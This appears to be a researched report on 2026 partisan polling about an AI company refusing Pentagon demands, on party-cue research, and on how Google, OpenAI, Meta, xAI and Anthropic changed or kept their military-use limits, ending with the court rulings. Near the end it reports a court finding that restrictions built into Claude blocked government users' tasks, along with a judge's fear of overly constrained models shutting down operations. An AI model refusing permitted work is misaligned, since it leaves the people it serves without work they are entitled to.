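Wording could explain much of the 25-point gap. ITIF's question mentioned domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, which both worry many Republicans, so a Republican could back the company because of what it was refusing to do. YouGov's question mentioned no uses and offered only a choice between a company and the military. A Republican who trusts the armed forces but dislikes autonomous weapons could answer "company" to the first question and "military" to the second without changing his mind.

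Another part of YouGov's wording works in the opposite direction. The Pentagon asked to use AI for all lawful purposes, but YouGov's phrase was "any way it wants". This made the military's side sound more extreme than it was and should have put some people off, yet 47% of Republicans chose that option. Wording can also change answers within a single survey. In the poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 29% agreed that AI weapons should be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, but only 13% opposed requiring a human operator to approve it.

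The polls also sampled different groups. ITIF and Quinnipiac interviewed adults, YouGov adult citizens, Change Research registered voters and Data for Progress likely voters. Voters follow politics more closely than non-voters and tend to be more partisan, so a sample of voters would probably show a wider gap on the same day with the same question. The share of unsure respondents also varied, from 6% when Data for Progress asked about citizens' data to 32% in YouGov's poll. When it is easy to answer "unsure", undecided partisans can avoid taking sides, which makes the gap look smaller. Among YouGov's respondents who chose a side, 86% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans backed the companies, a gap of about 53 points, compared with 40 among all respondents.

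By the time of the March polls, the United States was also at war with Iran. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 88% of Democrats and Democratic leaners thought striking Iran was the wrong decision, while 71% of Republicans and Republican leaners thought it was the right one. People who oppose a war have a reason to want limits on the military, regardless of the Anthropic dispute. The war is the most likely explanation for some of Quinnipiac's wide partisan gaps, since its questions about targets and surveillance mentioned the military but no other part of the dispute. Opposition to AI surveillance did not rise in any group in that comparison. The gap widened entirely because of a shift among Republicans, who may have pictured a foreign enemy when they heard "security purposes".

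YouGov's question order may have sharpened this. Before respondents reached the question about AI companies, they had answered nine questions about Iran and rated Hegseth, whom 29% viewed favourably and 43% unfavourably (YouGov, 2026), so many were probably already thinking about the administration. Even a few words can signal party. Data for Progress and ITIF used the name "Department of War", which 90% of Democrats disapproved of in July, while Republicans approved of it by 51% to 30% (YouGov, 2026).

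Republicans may also have opposed letting companies veto uses of their AI before Trump took a position. More than half supported using emergency laws against AI companies before he commented on the dispute. Axios reported in May that Republicans trusted most AI companies more than Democrats did, so general hostility to AI firms does not seem to be the reason. Deference to the armed forces is a more likely reason, and it would explain why 65% of Republicans accepted a company's limits against the wishes of "the government" but only 24% accepted its restrictions on "the military".

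Earlier experiments give a rough idea of how much a leader could have added. In the study with twenty policies, Trump's conservative cue had the same effect as if 7 or 8 in every 100 Republicans had switched sides. Republican support for company restrictions was 19 points lower in YouGov's poll than in ITIF's. The president's post could have had a smaller effect on the whole party because many Republicans had not heard about the dispute, or a larger one because of its insult and its repetition in the news. A plausible guess is that leaders account for a third to a half of the 19 points, and that wording, the war and the order of questions account for much of the rest, but no experiment has measured this.

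The 64-point gap in the Change Research poll measures something different because the question named Hegseth. It shows what voters say when they know which politician is on the other side. Much of that is cue-taking by definition, and some will have been expressive responding. This may be the figure that matters to an administration trying to win a public argument, because politicians' names are part of such arguments. But it is a poor guide to how many Republicans had changed their minds about whether companies may set limits.

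A simple experiment in March could have separated these causes, but none of the polls ran one. A pollster could have asked half of a sample ITIF's question word for word and the other half the same question with "Defense Secretary Hegseth disagrees" added. Comparing the first half's answers with February's would have shown any change since Trump's post, and comparing the two halves would have shown the effect of Hegseth's name.

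Later surveys have not filled the gap. The summary of YouGov's poll of 25 to 27 July covers AI and defence spending but does not include the March question on company limits. The Annenberg Public Policy Center came closest to a panel spanning the dispute. It re-interviewed 1,241 people who had answered its February and March survey, but asked them nothing about military uses of AI (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

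The Annenberg panel shows no sign that Trump's attack on Anthropic, a company known for its caution, turned Republicans against AI regulation in general. Between the first wave, from 17 February to 20 March, and the second, in June and July, the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 53% to 58% among Republicans and from 77% to 80% among Democrats, so the gap narrowed slightly. However, the 5-point rise among Republicans is small enough to be chance, and some of them had already heard the president's attack when they first answered.

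## Do opinions taken from a leader last?

In March 2026, 62% of Republicans told Change Research that they sided with Hegseth over Anthropic. A respondent might say this because they have come to believe that companies should not restrict the armed forces. They might also have no view on defence contracts and be showing loyalty, or be guessing because they had never heard of Anthropic until the pollster named it.

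One poll cannot tell these apart, but they should behave differently afterwards. The table gives the pattern one would expect from each.

| Source of the answer | Asked again later, with no new cue | Offered money for accuracy (factual questions) | After the leader reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed belief | Usually the same answer | Same answer | Old answer may survive for a while |
| Show of loyalty | Same answer, if she remembers the leader's position | Less partisan answer | New answer as soon as she hears |
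| Guess | Often a different answer | "Don't know", or another guess | No clear pattern |

### Answers that change by themselves

The classic evidence on guessing in surveys comes from political scientist Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), which used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance.

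Converse's most telling case was a question about whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business. Answers two years apart had a correlation of roughly 0.3, and so did answers four years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the four-year correlation should have been much lower, about 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Converse concluded that a small group held firm opinions throughout and that nearly everyone else answered at random.

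Christopher Achen, another political scientist, objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same pattern even if everyone had a stable opinion. A formula that the sociologist David Heise published in 1969 shows why the dispute is hard to settle. With three interviews, the reliability of a question, meaning how well it captures whatever opinion people have, is:

reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃

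Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on. If all three correlations are 0.3, reliability is 0.3, and the formula implies that the underlying opinions are perfectly stable. So the same numbers fit both a public with few opinions and a public with firm opinions answering a bad question. Zaller and Feldman's explanation, that people have mixed feelings and sample from them, lies between the two.

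The share of people who say "not sure" roughly indicates how many would otherwise guess. In the March 2026 poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 57% supported limits on the government's use of AI surveillance and 17% were unsure. But 31% were unsure what the government should do about a company that refused to allow certain uses. That question had more options, which explains some of the difference, but people also seem to have thought less about company refusals than about surveillance.

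### Paying for the right answer

To detect expressive responding, researchers offer people money for accuracy. John Bullock and three colleagues did this in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), using questions on which Democrats and Republicans usually disagree, such as whether the deficit or unemployment had risen under a particular president. In one experiment, each correct answer improved a respondent's chance of winning a $200 gift card, and the gap between the parties' answers shrank by about 55%. In another, the gap shrank by about 60% when respondents received small payments for correct answers, and by about 80% when they also received a smaller payment for answering "don't know".

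Suppose the parties' answers to a question differ by 20 points without payment. By these figures, the difference falls to about 8 points when correct answers earn money, and to about 4 when "don't know" does too. Roughly 12 of the original 20 points would then be loyalty, 4 would come from people who did not know and picked the answer that flattered their party, and 4 would be real disagreement. This split is approximate because some people may give whatever answer they think the researcher considers correct to get the money, which would exaggerate the loyalty, while others may stay loyal because the payment is only a few cents, which would understate it.

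People sometimes show loyalty to a leader by contradicting what they can see. Just after Trump's 2017 inauguration, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans two unlabelled photographs, one of Barack Obama's 2009 inauguration and one of Trump's, and asked which crowd was larger. Trump's was visibly smaller, but about 15% of Trump voters chose it, compared with 2% of Hillary Clinton's voters. Even when the question was about Trump himself, only a minority of his voters gave a plainly false answer.

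Researchers cannot use this method directly on the dispute over company limits, because the question "Should an AI company be able to refuse the Pentagon?" has no correct answer to reward. They could pay people for correct answers about facts used as reasons, such as what Anthropic's rules forbid. They could also let people give up money to support their opinion, as Kashner and Stalinski did when they let people donate part of a bonus. But a Republican might give up 10 cents out of party loyalty as readily as another would out of conviction, so this approach would screen out casual answers without separating strong loyalty from belief.

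### Do voters follow policies or people?

Voters may agree with a leader because they chose him for his policies, or because they liked him for other reasons and then adopted his policies. Gabriel Lenz's *Follow the Leader?* (2012) separated these explanations using panel surveys taken before and after an issue became prominent. If voters choose by policy, those who already shared a candidate's position should become more supportive of him once the campaign draws attention to the issue. If they follow, those who already liked the candidate should move towards his position.

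One of Lenz's cases was the 2000 presidential election, when George W. Bush proposed letting workers invest part of their Social Security taxes and Al Gore opposed it. Many people learned during the campaign where the candidates stood and then adopted the view of the one they already preferred. Voters' earlier views on the proposal did little to change which candidate they supported. Across a range of countries and issues, Lenz found that voters often judge leaders on performance, such as the state of the economy, but rarely on policy. By that reasoning, a president could lose more support if an AI weapon killed American soldiers than he would for deciding to build it.

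But people cannot follow a position they do not know about. In the 2012 YouGov article *Informed voters should see psychiatrists*, Lenz reported that only about 60% of respondents knew that Obama and the Democrats favoured more pro-choice policies than Romney and the Republicans, even though the parties had disagreed about abortion for decades. Far fewer people can know where party leaders stand on a clause in an AI contract, which limits how many could have copied their position in 2026.

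On moral issues, people may change parties to fit their opinions. Paul Goren and Christopher Chapp found in *Moral Power* (2017) that Americans' views on abortion and gay rights predicted later changes in their party identification better than party identification predicted later changes in those views. If some people object to autonomous weapons with the same conviction, a president who embraced the weapons might lose their support instead of changing their minds. Horowitz and Maxey's evidence suggests that such people exist, but nobody has followed them over time.

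### When a party turned around

Parties rarely reverse themselves on a major issue while researchers are already interviewing the same voters, but this happened twice in Denmark in 2010 and 2011. Slothuus, Petersen and Rathlev, who describe their study in *Politiske partier som opinionsledere* (2012), knew that the financial crisis would force a debate about public spending, so they began asking about possible welfare cuts before any party had proposed them. They invited 5,266 members of an online panel, of whom 2,902 answered the first survey in February 2010, and 2,344 of those agreed to further contact.

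The centre-right government had repeatedly denied that it would cut unemployment benefits, and the savings package it published on 19 May 2010 left them unchanged. Six days later, it agreed to halve the benefit period from four years to two. In his New Year speech on 1 January 2011, Prime Minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen proposed abolishing an early-retirement scheme that his ministers had promised to keep. The researchers surveyed the panel shortly before the benefits decision and again soon after each announcement.

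To estimate the effect, one compares the parties' supporters with similar people whose party did not change its position:

effect of the reversal = change among the party's own voters − change among similar voters of other parties

Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021) report in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* that support for cuts rose about 15 points more among the party's own voters than among other voters on both issues they studied. For example, a rise from 30% to 47% among the party's voters and from 20% to 22% among the others would give an effect of 17 − 2 = 15 points. Many of the party's supporters went from opposing the cuts to supporting them, though some stood to lose money. The study surveyed the same people repeatedly, so people switching parties cannot explain the shift.

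Slothuus and Bisgaard describe the effects as durable and suspect that survey experiments underestimate parties' influence. The government gave reasons for the cuts, mainly the budget deficit, so its voters may have responded to arguments as well as to the party. The study also did not distinguish voters who came to believe in the cuts from those who supported them out of loyalty. But voters clearly did not keep their old opinions once the party had abandoned them.

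A centre-left Finnish government provided a second test by passing two reforms at once. The popular one extended compulsory education, and the unpopular one ended the "retirement tube", which supported older laid-off workers until they could draw a pension. *Putting partisan influence into political context*, by Nemčok, Wass and Vesa, describes the two reforms, and a 2025 article by Nemčok et al. found that the governing parties' voters moved towards both. This suggests that voters on the left, like those on the right, can follow their party in supporting welfare cuts.

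A similar shift happened in the United States, though it was measured less carefully. LSE (2020) notes that Republicans had supported free trade for years but quickly turned against it during Trump's 2016 campaign. If Trump ended his dispute with Anthropic, the Danish evidence suggests that many Republicans would accept the company's limits within weeks.

### How fast a single cue fades

The Danish voters heard about the reversals for months, whereas most survey experiments show people one cue and measure the effect minutes later. In *Estimating the Persistence of Party Cue Influence in a Panel Survey Experiment*, Tappin and Hewitt surveyed people again after three days. In January 2021, 773 Americans completed both surveys. On each of five issues, including foreign aid and single-payer healthcare, the researchers randomly decided whether a respondent saw the opposing positions of Trump and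 Obama. The cue moved opinion towards the respondent's own side by about half a point on a seven-point scale. Three days later, 48% of the effect remained, though the range of uncertainty was wide, from 10% to 84%.

People might have remembered their answers from the first survey and repeated them. To check, Tappin and Hewitt waited until the second survey to ask half the respondents for their opinions. The effect lasted at least as well in this group. This makes a momentary reaction to the question an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out loyalty, since someone who remembers Trump's position for three days can say they agree with it because it is his.

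In a different experiment, the political scientist Alexander Coppock found that a smaller cue effect had vanished after ten days. The two results agree if effects fade at a steady rate:

share remaining after t days = 0.48^(t/3)

At this rate, about 9% of a cue's effect remains after ten days, which is too little to detect because the effect was small to begin with. The effects of arguments seem to last longer. Coppock and two colleagues found that newspaper opinion pieces kept about half of their effect for up to a month. A cue may therefore move opinion more than an argument does on the day of the speech but less a few weeks later, although no experiment has yet compared the two on the same issues.

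Political leaders repeat themselves, so the effects of their cues can add up. If a cue moves supporters by 4 points, half of the effect fades every three days and a new cue arrives every three days, the total effect climbs towards 8 points just after each cue and 4 points just before the next. That is an upper estimate, because supporters who already know the president's view learn little from hearing it again. On these assumptions, most of the effect of a week of attacks on Anthropic would fade within two weeks if the subject dropped out of the news, though a court case or a new insult could restore it.

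### A Republican signal for human control

Nine months after the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, the administration publicly supported a version of the principle the company had invoked. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had agreed in Shenzhen "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI", for "super intelligence", is the administration's preferred term for AI. AsiaOne published the Reuters report of the interview as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

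This is at most a weak cue to voters from their party's leaders that machines should not decide to kill. It came from Bessent, the Treasury secretary, on a business channel. Voice of America reported in November that the agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks, and neither government has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent also narrowed his wording as he spoke, from "any military decisions" to a rule that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A general who orders a swarm of autonomous drones into battle satisfies that rule, even if no human decides on any of the individual attacks.

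Other parts of the administration were sending different signals. Hegseth had proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Pentagon officials set deadlines for it two months later. In the CNBC interview, Bessent also said American AI companies had to stay ahead of "dangerous" Chinese models. Appeals to rivalry are among the arguments most likely to weaken support for limits. In a 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 adults, support for American AI weapons rose to 53% when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was building them (Axios, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 2025).

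Leaders of both parties, though, have now said much the same thing about the broad principle. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. Zaller's model predicts that opinion moves the same way in both parties when their leaders agree. Support has little room to rise here, since 81% of each party already supported the principle, so the more likely benefit is that Republicans keep supporting it. In the New Zealand flag dispute, strong party supporters who already agreed with their party changed their minds less than weak supporters did, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Voters' Preexisting Opinions Shift to Align with Political Party Positions*.

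No poll published by early December 2026 appears to have measured whether Bessent's remarks had any effect. YouGov interviewed 1,623 citizens for *The Economist* from 20 to 23 November and asked about Trump's meetings with Xi and Vladimir Putin, the speed of AI's progress and how much to regulate it. Interviews for the Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) took place from 4 to 12 November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Half of young Americans see Israel as an enemy*. That was before Bessent's remarks, so the results can serve only as a baseline.

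### Three forecasts

Support for human control over lethal force will probably last. If a pollster repeats ITIF's February 2026 question at the end of 2027, more than 70% of each party should still want a human to make the final decision, with a partisan gap below 10 points. Americans held this view before any leader took a side, many of them for moral reasons, and no prominent politician is arguing against it. Opinions on particular weapons are much less secure. In February, ITIF found that 49% of adults favoured researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and only 21% favoured deployment. Many of the 49% could accept deployment if a president they trusted said that a rival had gone first or that a human was supervising.

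Most Americans will probably keep opposing domestic AI surveillance, but the party that worries more will change with the presidency. In February, opposition was 18 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans. Between the Bush and Obama years, the partisan gap on the only monitoring question that kept the same wording swung by 20 points. If a Democrat takes office in January 2029, a swing of that size would erase the current gap, and a larger one would make Republicans the more worried party. If Republicans keep the White House, the gap should stay roughly where it is.

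Opinion on **companies refusing the military** is the least stable of the three. Many people have no view, answers depend heavily on the question's wording, and Trump and Hegseth have publicly taken a side. The partisan gap should narrow as the Anthropic dispute leaves the news, but a gap of 10 to 30 points on ITIF's wording seems likely while Trump is president. Republican deference to the armed forces is older than the dispute and should outlast it. But that support may be weakening too, because the share of all Americans with a great deal of confidence in the military has fallen to its lowest level since the Reagan Institute began its survey. A settlement between Trump and Anthropic could quickly close most of the gap, and a conflict between a Democratic president and an AI company could reverse it.

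### A panel to test them

A panel survey could test all three forecasts if it began before the new Congress, which Democrats won in November's midterms, starts holding hearings. It would interview the same 1,000 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans every six months until the summer of 2029, after the next president takes office. The margin of error for a change in one party's opinion is about:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × (1 − r) / n)

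n is the number of people in the party, and r is the correlation between their answers in the two interviews. With separate samples, r is 0 and the margin is 4.4 points. If people's answers correlate at 0.5, the margin falls to 3.1 points.

Each interview would include ITIF's questions word for word, without naming any politician. A random half of the sample would then answer another question that stated a leader's position. Respondents would also say where they think their party's leaders stand. Leeper and Slothuus (2016) surveyed a panel before and during a Danish referendum campaign to study how people learn their party's view and whether they form an opinion at all once they know it. After a major event, such as a settlement with Anthropic, short follow-up surveys at three, ten and thirty days would show how fast the event's effect faded.

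| Forecast | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Support for human control lasts | Republican support falls by 15 points or more after a leader attacks the principle, and stays down a month later |
| Worry about surveillance changes sides with the presidency | The same people give the same answers before and after a change of party in the White House |
| Opinion on company refusals depends on who is in the dispute | Republicans' answers barely move after Trump settles with a company or a Democratic president confronts one |

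Answering the same questions every six months may make panel members pay more attention to AI. Researchers would therefore need to ask a fresh sample the same questions each time and check whether its answers matched the panel's.

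## Which limits on military and surveillance use have AI companies kept?

Voters can defend a company's limits on military and surveillance use only while the company keeps them. Of five large American developers, only Anthropic has kept a limit that the Pentagon told it to drop, and by then it had agreed to give up most of its other restrictions on military work. Google deleted its pledge on weapons and surveillance. OpenAI replaced a ban on military use with narrower rules, Meta made an exception to its ban for the United States and later for U.S. allies, and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms without a public dispute.

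A company limit can take four forms, which differ in who can undo them.

| Form | What it is | Who can change it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| Public principle | A statement of what the company will not do | The company alone, in a day |
| Usage policy | Terms that customers accept in order to use a model | The company alone, by publishing a new version, though a large customer can negotiate its own |
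| Contract clause | A term that both sides sign | Both sides together, though either can decline to renew |
| Technical safeguard | Training that makes a model refuse, or software that blocks requests | Whoever runs the model, sometimes only by replacing it |

### Google's pledge

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter objecting to the work, and about a dozen later resigned over it. On 1 June Google told staff it would not renew the contract. Six days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published a set of AI principles.

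Google's principles said it would not build weapons, other technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people, or surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms. Both the weapons and surveillance limits were open to interpretation. Software that sorts drone footage for an air force is arguably not a weapon, and governments disagree about surveillance norms. Pichai also wrote that Google would keep working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In December 2022 the company won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion.

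Google's staff clearly acted before its management did in 2018, since the company had defended its part in Maven until they objected. Public opinion is a less likely cause of the company's change in position, because most Americans in Carpenter's 2013 poll already opposed autonomous weapons and Google still joined the project.

On 4 February 2025, Google removed its list of AI applications that it would not pursue. In a post explaining the new principles, senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis cited global competition in AI and argued that democracies should lead AI development. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but names no application it will refuse. In 2018, Hassabis had signed a Future of Life Institute pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons.

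Google's main rivals had opened their models to defence customers during the previous year, which fits the explanation in the post. But Trump had also taken office two weeks earlier and immediately revoked Biden's main order on AI. A company hoping for federal contracts had reason to adjust to the new president without saying so. The timing doesn't show whether competition or the new president mattered more. A change in public opinion is an unlikely cause, because no poll had found growing support for AI weapons among Americans.

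### OpenAI's ban, Meta's exception and xAI

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned both weapons development and "military and warfare" uses. On 10 January OpenAI published a shorter policy that still banned customers from developing or using weapons with its models but no longer mentioned the military. The Intercept reported the change two days later. OpenAI said it wanted clearer rules and was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. By the end of the year it had partnered with the arms maker Anduril to improve defences against drones, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million.

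Few people outside OpenAI had discussed the old ban before the company dropped it, so neither voters nor a public demand from the government can have forced the change. The work with DARPA suggests that a customer was waiting, and OpenAI may have wanted that business whether or not anyone in government had asked for a new policy.

Meta releases the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can run them on their own computers. Llama's usage policy banned military, warfare and espionage uses. On 4 November 2024 Meta announced that American defence and security agencies, and more than a dozen contractors including Lockheed Martin and Palantir, could use Llama anyway. It later extended the exception to allied governments. Three days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military tool on an older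 Llama model. Meta had probably been planning the exception before that report, since a company can hardly line up a dozen partners in three days. The Chinese tool shows how little the ban could do, because Meta cannot see what people do with a model on their own machines or take the model back.

Elon Musk's company xAI had no comparable limit to abandon. Its acceptable-use policy forbids helping people build weapons of mass destruction but does not exclude the armed forces. The company received a Pentagon contract in July 2025 alongside Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and in February 2026 Axios reported that it had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. Musk, too, had signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, but the pledge was voluntary and he signed it as an individual, so it did not bind xAI.

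### Anthropic's two exceptions

Anthropic's limits are the best documented because its lawsuits made the records public. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three protections on the commercial version of Claude: training, safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity as it happens, and a usage policy. National-security customers use a separate version, Claude Gov, with much weaker safeguards. These safeguards give each request a risk score, but they cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

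The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one. By January 2026 it permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

Those two prohibitions were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, and it could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it. If an officer had used Claude to sift through Americans' data, Anthropic would have learned of it only if someone had told the company. The prohibitions therefore depended on the Pentagon keeping its word, and on the threat of a public or legal dispute if it did not.

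The two limits Anthropic kept did not rule out using Claude in combat. The Pentagon began using it in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that commanders also used it to assess intelligence and identify targets during the first strikes on Iran, hours after Trump had ordered agencies to stop using it. The Pentagon would not confirm this. These uses would not have broken the limits as long as people decided on each attack, and the surveillance limit protected only Americans. Anthropic had never promised to keep its AI out of war, even if some voters supported the company for that reason.

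In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth instructed officials to write "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services. From then on, any supplier with its own limits was in conflict with department policy.

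Dario Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December to 4 March. Besides the reasons he later gave in public, Amodei argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The polls that found support for company limits came after Anthropic had taken its position, so they cannot explain it. According to the order, Anthropic's own reason was that dropping the two limits would have defeated the purpose it was founded for. Staff and customers who expected Anthropic to keep the limits may have made it harder to back down, but the emails do not show how much they mattered.

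### What OpenAI signed instead

Hours after Trump's post on 27 February, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists three red lines: no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system. As written, this is one more limit than Anthropic had insisted on.

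OpenAI also said it had better means of enforcing its limits. It keeps full discretion over its "safety stack", the software that checks what a model is asked and what it answers. Its own security-cleared staff are involved in the work, and its models run only in the cloud. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI* explains that the cloud condition keeps the models off devices in the field. This matters for weapons because a drone that has lost its connection could not be running an OpenAI model. OpenAI asked the government to offer the same terms to every AI company and told officials that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply-chain risk.

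The contract is weaker than the list of red lines. The text OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use the company's system for all lawful purposes, and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a human decision on each attack, so a weapon could comply and still be autonomous in the ordinary sense. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so the Pentagon could not loosen the limit later by rewriting its rules, but this does not make the limit any stricter.

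Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argued within days that OpenAI's claim to have ruled out mass domestic surveillance looked "misleading at best". Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge. On Monday 2 March, after a weekend of criticism from users and employees, Sam Altman said OpenAI had rushed. He wrote that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. OpenAI then announced additional language that barred the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans and required a new agreement before intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) could use it.

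OpenAI's revised agreement is the only case among the five companies in which a limit became tighter soon after a public outcry. The timing makes the outcry the most likely cause, but Altman described the first version as an attempt to calm the dispute, and OpenAI's lawyers may have been pressing for clearer terms anyway. The original agreement is easier to explain because the government had just expelled a competitor, which gave OpenAI an opportunity to replace it.

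The Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI seems inconsistent with its stated fear that Anthropic might disable or alter a model during an operation. Anthropic had no technical means of doing so, and OpenAI, by its own account, kept more control over its system than Anthropic had. Sabotage may never have been the real concern, or the Pentagon may have cared mainly about the words "all lawful purposes", which OpenAI accepted and Anthropic did not. The courts divided over much the same question.

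### Two laws, two rulings

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Section 3252 of the military code lets the defence secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military systems. The other, a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing, requires companies to bring any challenge directly to an appeals court. Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in San Francisco and one in Washington.

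Anthropic had early success in only one of its lawsuits. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, Trump's ban on federal use of Claude, and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. With a war under way, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military obtains AI, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

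The final rulings went the same two ways.

| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | The 2018 supply-chain law |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon thought essential |
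| Danger to military systems | No evidence that Anthropic could or would sabotage Claude | Ample support for a risk, since restrictions in Claude had blocked government tasks |
| Fair procedure | Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand | Anthropic had prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision |

Lin relied heavily on what officials had done. Days before calling Anthropic a danger, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. On 2 March Michael signed a memo describing Anthropic as a hostile party, and two days later he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In the memo he also complained that Anthropic had been "increasingly hostile" in the press, which Lin treated as direct evidence that the company's speech was a reason for the penalty. In court the government conceded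 that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued instead that it could not trust Anthropic.

Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, gave more weight to the restrictions themselves. He found that limits built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin's order describes one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The majority also noted a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation. According to the San Francisco record, an unnamed Anthropic executive had raised a question about that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company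 did not object.

Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. That fear is reasonable for AI in general but is a weaker argument about Claude Gov, which had no safeguard that could block a request, although a model's training can still lead it to refuse. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law was about suppliers that might sabotage a product or extract data, and that its history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

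On speech, the rulings disagree more about motive than about law. Both courts accepted that the government may choose its suppliers, and Lin said the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude. The disagreement matters to other companies because, under the Washington ruling, a company's refusal of a contract term can itself count as evidence of danger.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority overlooked plain evidence of retaliation and allowed the Pentagon to act without any prior process (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed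 rulings that had favoured the executive. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and they may not resemble a dispute over military purchasing during a war. Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 law stands, and the Pentagon and its contractors cannot use Claude in the work it covers.

### What refusing cost

Anthropic's direct contract was worth at most $100 million a year for two years. The company told the San Francisco court that the full set of penalties would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50% to 100%, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times the contract's maximum annual value. The larger threat came from Hegseth's order to contractors, which covered business unrelated to the military, and from the fear it spread. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic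 with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

These were projections, and Anthropic had a strong incentive to emphasise the damage. Lin's injunction stopped much of it within a month, and the government told her that Anthropic's valuation had risen since. She answered that the rise reflected her injunction. Anthropic still says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, but how much it has actually lost is unclear.

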